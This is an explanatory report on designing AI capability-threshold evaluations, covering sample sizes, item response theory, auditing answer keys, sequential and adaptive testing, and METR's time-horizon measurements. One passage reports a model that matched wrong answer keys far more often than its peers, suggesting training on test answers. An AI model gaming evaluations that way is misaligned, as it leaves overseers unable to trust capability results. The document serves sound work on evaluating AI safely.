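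Measuring a 40-hour horizon well would take a lot of human work. With a β of 0.6, a model with a 20-hour horizon solves about 40% of 40-hour tasks, 10 points below the 50% that defines the horizon. Under the worst-case formula given earlier, an evaluator who relied only on tasks of that length would need about 155 of them for an 80% chance of ruling out a 40-hour horizon for this model. Timing one person on each task would take 6,200 hours, or about three years of full-time work, even if everyone succeeded on the first attempt.

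### Horizons as outside evidence

METR has used its time horizon when judging how dangerous a model is, though no developer uses it as a formal capability threshold. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR cited the model's estimated time horizon of 2.7 hours in concluding that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. The upper limit of the estimate was below 6 hours, so the conclusion didn't require much precision.

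METR could not use the time horizon that way for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion is plausible, but a trend is poor evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

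By February, METR (2026) was describing the enlarged suite as nearly saturated and calling for longer tasks. On 20 November it published new measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. The lengths of the new tasks are also estimates, so it remains uncertain how long people would take to complete them.

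The open-ended tasks address a different gap, because most earlier tasks had answers that a program could check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If automating AI research requires this kind of judgment, these failures are evidence that the models can't yet do it, however long their time horizon on coding tasks is. But staff ratings are harder for outsiders to check than automated scores.

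METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on research directly. Newsroom America reports that METR published a heavily redacted study earlier in November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic's threshold for AI research describes a speedup of that size, which a count of solved tasks doesn't measure.

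## How to design a test that can decide at a threshold

Before anyone writes an item, a developer can work out how precise the test has to be. The developer first decides how large a difference in ability would change the safeguards, and how often it can accept each of the two possible mistakes. Those choices determine how many items the test needs and how difficult they should be. The developer then has to check the items for label errors and state in advance what it will do if the result is too close to call.

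### The margin and the error rates

No test can separate a model exactly at the threshold from one just below it, and none needs to, because both require the same safeguards. The developer needs two levels of ability, the capability threshold itself and a lower level at which it would be content to leave its safeguards as they are. For models between the two, either decision is acceptable.

As a running example, suppose a model at a cyber threshold would solve half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and the developer considers a model safe if it would solve only a quarter.

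The lower level is hard to choose if the threshold is vague. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want thresholds to be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain. Most of the company thresholds they list are not quantitative, but the AI company Magic names a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws. A developer with that threshold can at least ask whether it would act differently at a fivefold cut, though it still has to translate both figures into success rates on a test. For this kind of translation, Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that combine test results with other evidence about attackers. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), which applies early stopping to model comparisons, warns that choosing such margins often takes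 statistical expertise or knowledge of the subject. Here knowledge of the subject is the harder requirement, because the margin depends on how dangerous a slightly weaker model would be.

The tolerated error rates depend on what each mistake costs. Thompson (2007), in *A Practitioner’s Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing*, a guide to pass/fail exams, describes a method in which the test's owner assigns a cost to each kind of mistake and minimises the expected total. If missing a dangerous model costs *R* times as much as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability that the model is at the threshold exceeds

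1 / (*R* + 1)

That is 5% when *R* is 19 and 1% when *R* is 99. People can dispute any value of *R*, but a developer that publishes one has at least said how it weighs the two mistakes.

In the example, the developer accepts a 5% chance of clearing a model at the threshold and a 20% chance of flagging the safe one. A test of 23 tasks is enough to achieve about these error rates if the developer clears any model that solves 7 or fewer. If the developer instead considered a model that solves 40% of tasks safe, the test would need about 155 tasks, according to the sample-size formula used for the 45 coding tasks.

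The same calculation can also start from the number of items in an existing test and give the smallest gap the test can reliably detect. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* puts that gap at 8.8 points for a comparison between two models on 500 items. When one model is compared with a fixed threshold, with the error rates above, 500 items can detect a gap of 5.6 points, partly because the threshold has no sampling error.

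### Placing items at the threshold

These numbers assume tasks that a model at the threshold would solve half of the time. Item response theory shows why that is the best difficulty to aim for. Its most common form gives the chance that a model solves an item as

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the item. The slope *a* describes how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a model one unit below solves it 27%. The safe model in the example is 1.1 units below the threshold.

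How much one answer reveals about ability is called the item's information:

information = *a*² *P* (1 − *P*)

An item's information is largest at *P* = 0.5 and, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) notes, approaches zero as the outcome becomes nearly certain. We learn almost nothing from seeing a model solve an item that everyone expected it to solve. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information from all the items.

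Suppose a test has 40 items with *a* = 1, all with difficulty at the threshold. For a model at the threshold, each item contributes 0.25 to the test information, so the total is 10 and the standard error is 1/√10 = 0.32. If the items are 3 units too easy, the model solves 95% of them and each contributes only 0.045, so the total is 1.8 and the standard error is 0.74.

| How far the items lie below the threshold | Share solved by a model at the threshold | Standard error with 40 items | Items needed for an error of 0.32 |
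|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 0.32 | 40 |
| 1 unit | 73% | 0.36 | 51 |
| 2 units | 88% | 0.49 | 95 |
| 3 units | 95% | 0.74 | about 220 |
| 4 units | 98% | 1.19 | about 570 |

A developer that reuses an old, easy test needs more than five times as many items as one that writes new items at the right level. The same figures apply to items that are too hard. With a standard error of 0.32 and the error rates chosen above, a developer can distinguish a model at the threshold from one 0.8 units below it, which would solve 31% of the items.

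Sharper items help only if their difficulty is close to the threshold. With *a* = 2, 40 items at the threshold give a standard error of 0.16, half as large as before. If the same items are 3 units too easy, the error is 1.6, more than twice that of equally easy but blunter items, because the model solves nearly all of the sharper ones.

Nobody knows exactly where a capability threshold lies on such a scale, so it is safer to spread the items over a range of difficulties than to concentrate them at the presumed threshold. Spacing 40 items evenly from 2 units below the presumed threshold to 2 units above it raises the standard error at that threshold only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.36. If the true threshold is 3 units higher than the developer thought, the standard error there is 0.62 with the spread test and 0.74 with the concentrated one.

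In the formula, *P* approaches 100% as ability grows. If 20% of the items have label errors that mark correct work as wrong, the average score approaches only the effective ceiling of 80%. An evaluator who doesn't know this will underestimate every model. A model exactly at the threshold scores 40% instead of 50%, so it appears to be 0.4 units below the threshold, a larger error than the 0.32 from sampling. Even a perfect model, which scores 80%, appears to be only 1.4 units above the threshold.

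Knowing the share of bad items corrects this bias but doesn't restore the lost precision. When a strong model fails an item, a grading error is a more likely cause than a mistake by the model, so the failure reveals less about the model's ability. For items at the threshold, the information per item falls by a third, and matching the original precision takes 60 items instead of 40. For items 3 units too easy, it falls by 84%, and the number needed rises from about 220 to about 1,400.

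### Finding the faulty items

Finding the bad items therefore usually takes less work than writing enough new ones to compensate. In 2025 a team at MIT built what it called "platinum" benchmarks, cleaned so carefully that a perfect score should be possible. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* describes how the team took questions from fifteen popular tests, gave them to several leading models, and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. The team corrected wrong answers in the answer keys and deleted questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. It deleted 310 of the 3,062 questions in the fourteen text-only tests and corrected another 26. It deleted 352 of the 600 questions in the fifteenth test, which asks about images.

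Flawed questions caused 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, but only 5% on a test of high-school mathematics. After the cleaning, nearly every model still made real mistakes on nearly every test. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's last few failures on an old test are all due to flawed questions.

The team treats its count of bad questions as a lower bound, because it would have missed any on which all the models agreed with the key. Corrections can also introduce errors. Of 100 questions that another group had already checked, the two groups disagreed about one, where an expert in the other group had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

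A more recent method uses item response theory itself. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. On a sound item, abler models do better. On an item with a wrong key, they often do worse, because they find the right answer and lose the mark. Land and Bikel add two parameters to the formula, a lower limit *c* for lucky guesses and an upper limit *d*:

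*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

On a sound item, *d* is close to 1. They fit the curve to each item twice, with *d* fixed first at 1 and then at 0, and flag the item if the second fit explains the answers better.

They flagged 874 items. Of the 200 that looked most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled, excluding items on which either answer was defensible. Of all 874, 81% were either mislabelled or had two defensible answers, compared with 3% of the roughly 18,000 unflagged items, or about 550. They had therefore flagged only a little over half of the problem items.

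The 95% is also less certain than it sounds, because Land and Bikel could not have people check 20,000 items and instead used a strong model, GPT-5.4, to decide which keys were wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but strong models can share a mistake, which would make both the flags and GPT-5.4's judgments wrong. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten ablest models missed an item, reached 91.5%. Most of the evidence therefore comes from strong models disagreeing with the answer key, and the statistical model adds a few percentage points.

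A developer with a secret test would have fewer models to compare. Precision among the top 100 flags falls from 98% with the full panel to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. Land and Bikel also had to exclude items that every model got wrong, because such items have no pattern of success to analyse. In a new test of a dangerous ability, every model will often get the hardest items wrong, and a developer can't tell from the answers alone whether such an item is too difficult or broken.

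### Why experts should check successes as well as failures

Sound items can produce the same pattern as items with wrong keys. Land and Bikel flagged six items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and other experts verified. On these six, weak models seem to have guessed more or less at random, while stronger models chose the same plausible wrong option. Changing the keys to match the stronger models could have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review before changing any keys.

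Reviewers also need to check the questions the model passed. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 of 100 questions, and 10 of the answer keys are wrong. It gets 63 of the 90 questions with correct keys right. It also answers 7 of the other 10 correctly but loses those marks, while 2 of its 3 wrong answers happen to match the wrong keys. Its score is 65. Reviewers who check only its failures will add 7 marks and report 72, and those who check only its passes will remove 2 and report 63. Checking both gives the true score of 70.

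In a rule-out test, checking only the successful attempts is dangerous because it can only lower the score. Evaluators who suspect cheating easily fall into this habit. They are right to check the successes, but they should look just as hard for correct work that the grader rejected.

Hiding the scores from reviewers removes some of the temptation. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four models relabel samples from four datasets that test whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two experts from the research team then judged every example where the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label. They found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. When the models disagreed with more than 95% confidence, the original label was wrong over two-thirds of the time, but the models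 were still mistaken in many cases.

Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so they could not find errors that the models shared. A developer can estimate how many such errors remain by also sending reviewers a random sample of unflagged items. If all 60 items in a sample are sound, the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty items among the unflagged ones is about 5%.

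Questions with known wrong keys could help detect whether a model was trained on a test's answers. One model in Land and Bikel's panel matched the wrong keys on preference questions 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the answers, although Land and Bikel could not prove this. A developer could keep a few questions with wrong keys in the test, leave them out of the score, and investigate any model that matches those keys too often.

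### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

With sound items in the right place, a developer can often decide before using all of them. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how in the 1940s. After each task, the evaluator calculates how much more probable the results so far would be for a model at the threshold than for the safe one. In the example, a solved task doubles this ratio (0.5 / 0.25), and a failed one multiplies it by two-thirds (0.5 / 0.75). Testing stops when the ratio passes one of two limits:

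flag the model at (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate = 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75

clear the model at miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.05 / 0.80 = 1/16

The evaluator can turn these limits into counts before the test begins.

| Tasks attempted | Clear the model | Continue testing | Flag the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 solved | 1 to 4 | 5 or more |
| 10 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 5 | 6 or more |
| 20 | 4 or fewer | 5 to 8 | 9 or more |
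| 30 | 8 or fewer | 9 to 12 | 13 or more |
| 40 | 12 or fewer | 13 to 16 | 17 or more |

The safe model needs about 17 tasks on average and the model at the threshold needs 11 or 12, compared with 23 in the fixed test. A model that solves nothing can be cleared after seven tasks. The savings are smaller for models near the dividing line. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI tests, notes that separating two close models may take almost the full benchmark.

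An evaluator who wants to stop a test early needs a stopping rule designed for repeated checks. One who calculates an ordinary 95% interval ten times during a test, and stops as soon as it excludes the threshold, will wrongly exclude the threshold about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Wald's limits allow for checking after every task. They assume that tasks are independent, so the evaluator should present tasks in random order and treat closely related ones as a group.

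Evaluators usually run long AI tasks in parallel, so testing in batches is more practical than testing one task at a time. They can divide the tolerated miss rate between the batches. For example, a developer could clear a model that solves 13 or fewer of the first 40 tasks, and otherwise run 40 more and clear it if it solves 30 or fewer of all 80. Across both batches, the chance of clearing a model at the threshold is below 4%, and the safe model is cleared after the first batch about nine times in ten.

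Professional exams often choose each question to suit the candidate. According to NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the US licensing exam for nurses re-estimates a candidate's ability after every answer, picks a next question that should be neither too easy nor too hard, and stops when it is 95% certain which side of the passing standard the candidate is on. Researchers have adapted this method to AI. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests models' medical knowledge, starting with a random question and then choosing whichever question is most informative at the model's current estimated ability, until a preset criterion is met. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) chooses questions in the same way to track models as they improve during training.

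For a trigger decision, this kind of selection can waste items. An adaptive test gives a very strong model increasingly hard questions to measure its ability precisely, when the developer only needs to know that it is above the threshold. Thompson distinguishes items chosen to match the candidate from items chosen to be most informative at the cut score. With one threshold, items chosen for the cut score suit Wald's test better, and the developer can choose them before testing begins. Adapting to the model becomes more useful when a framework has several thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical.

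The pass rate on an adaptive test also need not match the pass rate on the full test, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out, because the items are chosen for how much they reveal about the model's ability. The method tries to choose items that the model has an even chance of solving, so weak and strong models can both end up near 50%. The developer would have to set its cut score on the ability scale rather than as a percentage.

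The UK AI Security Institute has published a tool that reduces the number of attempts without selecting items by difficulty. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how the tool stops testing an item, or a whole group of items, once the interval around the score is narrow enough. In nine trials with about 200 items and ten attempts at each, it would have removed 57% to 97% of the attempts. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average. Some of the reduction came from skipping whole items, since the trials that used continuous scores instead of pass or fail stopped after 54 to 142 of 2,000 attempts, too few to reach all 200 items. The comparison doesn't show how well the full set of items represents a wider class of tasks.

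The tool is more cautious where a rare success would matter most. If a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is and tests for longer. None of the nine trials had a success rate that low, and Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

### When the result is too close to call

In the example, a model that has solved 13 to 16 of 40 tasks is still in the undecided band. If no tasks are left, the developer has to follow a rule that it should have written down before the test. *Are We Testing Too Much?* lists accepting, rejecting, escalating and abstaining among the possible outcomes of a sequential test. Under a safety framework, a developer can escalate to human trials or outside evaluators, but it can't really abstain, because releasing a model without new safeguards has the same effect as clearing it.

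When a candidate reaches the maximum number of questions on the NCLEX nursing exam and the result is still uncertain, the exam drops the 95% requirement and passes anyone whose final estimate is at or above the standard. This would be a poor rule for a dangerous capability, because the developer would clear a model exactly at the threshold about half the time. The NCLEX rule for unfinished exams is a better one to copy, since it automatically fails a candidate who runs out of time before answering the minimum number of questions.

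Failing a nurse is the cautious outcome, and the equivalent for an AI model is to apply the safeguards until there is better evidence. Anthropic's earlier policy similarly required the company to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show otherwise. A complete rule would also state how many further tasks the developer may run, who chooses them and by what date, so that it can't keep testing until it gets a favourable result.

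### Reserve tiers and linked scales

Even a test of well-chosen difficulty will eventually become too easy. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* simulated a model improving through training and found that the most informative items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, changed drastically. The items that best separate this year's models will do little to separate much stronger ones.

A developer can prepare for this by writing a tier of harder items in advance and using it only once a model passes a preset score on the current tier, such as 85%. Suppose a test has 40 items at the first threshold and 40 more that are 3 units harder, near a second threshold. For a model at the second threshold, the standard error is 0.74 with the first tier alone and 0.29 with both tiers.

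Writing the tier early also means that no model has been trained on its items. And the developer avoids choosing items just because current models fail them, which tends to select for wrong answer keys. The main drawback is that most of the work goes into tasks that may sit unused for a year. But METR's suite had too few such tasks, with only five of 16 hours or more when models reached that level.

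Scores on different tiers are comparable only if both tiers are on the same scale. Testing the same models on both tiers can establish that scale. If a model solves 73% of an older test and 27% of a newer one, its ability is one unit above the older test's difficulty and one unit below the newer test's, so the newer test is two units harder. A later model that solves 73% of the newer test is three units above the older test's difficulty. It would score 95% on the older test, which is too close to the ceiling for a precise estimate.

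Linking the tests also adds error. With 40 items in each test, an estimate of the gap in difficulty from a single model has a standard error of 0.5 units. Using ten models would reduce this to about 0.16 if their errors were independent.

Epoch's Capabilities Index applies the same principle to whole benchmarks. It estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and an ability for each model, all together. Because the benchmarks have some models in common, developers can use the index to compare models that never took the same test. But it can't make up for a shortage of hard tests, as Anthropic found when its own version of the index gave an imprecise score for Claude Mythos Preview. An index built mainly from mathematics and coding would also be the wrong scale for a biology threshold, for which a developer would have to link several tests of the relevant biology.

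### Objections to a single scale

All this treats ability as a single number, but a model's ability varies between tasks. Land and Bikel measured how far each model's ability on individual parts of their data differed from its average. Reward models, which developers train to judge other models' answers, did better than their average on questions about preferred answers and worse on factual ones. The typical difference was 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, measured by the spread of ability between models. The single scale still predicted held-out answers fairly well, and it did worst on the parts with the most suspected label errors. One scale may therefore summarize ability reasonably well across similar tasks but poorly across different skills.

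Using a separate scale for each skill solves this but needs many more items. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of creating a threat. If a developer divides 40 items evenly among five stages, each stage has eight, and its standard error is at least 0.71. A single overall score would be more precise, but it could hide that a model is strong at four stages and unable to do the fifth.

Choosing items for their precision can also narrow what the test covers. The most informative items might all concern the same step of an attack, in which case a model could improve at every other step without raising its score. Exam designers deal with this by setting content requirements, which Thompson lists as an optional addition. A developer could set a minimum number of items for each skill and then pick the most informative items that meet those minimums. This gives up some precision to make sure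 the test covers every skill.

There may also be too few models to calibrate the items. According to Thompson, estimating item difficulty with item response theory can take up to 1,000 test-takers. AI developers have at most a few hundred models, and those trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so they provide less information than the same number of independent test-takers. Pilditch cites the lack of calibrated items for new and safety-critical tasks as a reason not to rely on adaptive selection. The shortage is worst at the threshold because most existing models are below it. Even if the abilities of 20 models are known exactly, the error in one item's estimated difficulty is about 0.45 units when the models' abilities match that difficulty, and more than a full unit when they are all 3 units below it. In a fixed test of 40 items, much of this error averages out. It affects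 an adaptive test more because the test uses estimated difficulties to choose which items to ask.

Thompson describes a simpler approach that works with small samples. The designer gives the items to two groups whose level is already known, such as licensed professionals and students, and keeps the items that best separate the groups. If 80% of professionals and 30% of students solve an item, solving it multiplies the odds that a test-taker belongs with the professionals by 2.7. If 60% of professionals and 50% of students solve it, the odds are multiplied by only 1.2. When no AI model is known to be above the threshold, human experts and novices could form the two groups. But tasks that people find difficult are not always difficult for models, so results from people only partly replace results from models.

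The last objection is practical, because Pilditch notes that a single task in some tests of AI agents can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computing, and the most realistic weapons tasks may be too dangerous to write down. Sequential testing reduces the expense but not the danger. Partial credit helps somewhat with both, because an evaluator learns more from how many steps a model completed than from a pass or fail, and the task can stop short of the most hazardous step. In Pilditch's trials, tests with continuous scores could drop 95% of their attempts on average, compared with 73% for pass/fail tests. But the more precise score measures progress only through the steps the developer was willing to include, which may leave out the most important one.

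### When a coarse test is enough

Many decisions don't need this much work. If a model is far below the threshold, ten tasks at the right level can be enough. Suppose the developer clears any model that solves at most one of them. A model at the threshold would solve half on average and have a 1% chance of being cleared. A model that can solve 2% of such tasks would be cleared 98% of the time. The developer can use a quick test like this for weaker models and save its larger bank of items for those that solve more than one task.

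Precision also matters less when the developer has already added the safeguards, because the result can't change them. Anthropic was in this position with its 45 coding tasks. A developer can also choose to add safeguards before testing if a miss would be much worse than unneeded safeguards. If *R* is 99, it should add them whenever the chance that the model is at the threshold is above 1%. For a model near the threshold, no feasible number of tasks is likely to bring the chance that low, so the developer might as well add the safeguards and spend its testing budget elsewhere.

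That reasoning weakens as safeguards become more burdensome, for example when they block legitimate medical research or delay a release by months. It also can't justify removing them later. To lift a precautionary safeguard, a developer has to show that the model is below the threshold. If the model is near the threshold, this requires the precise test that the developer was able to skip at the start.
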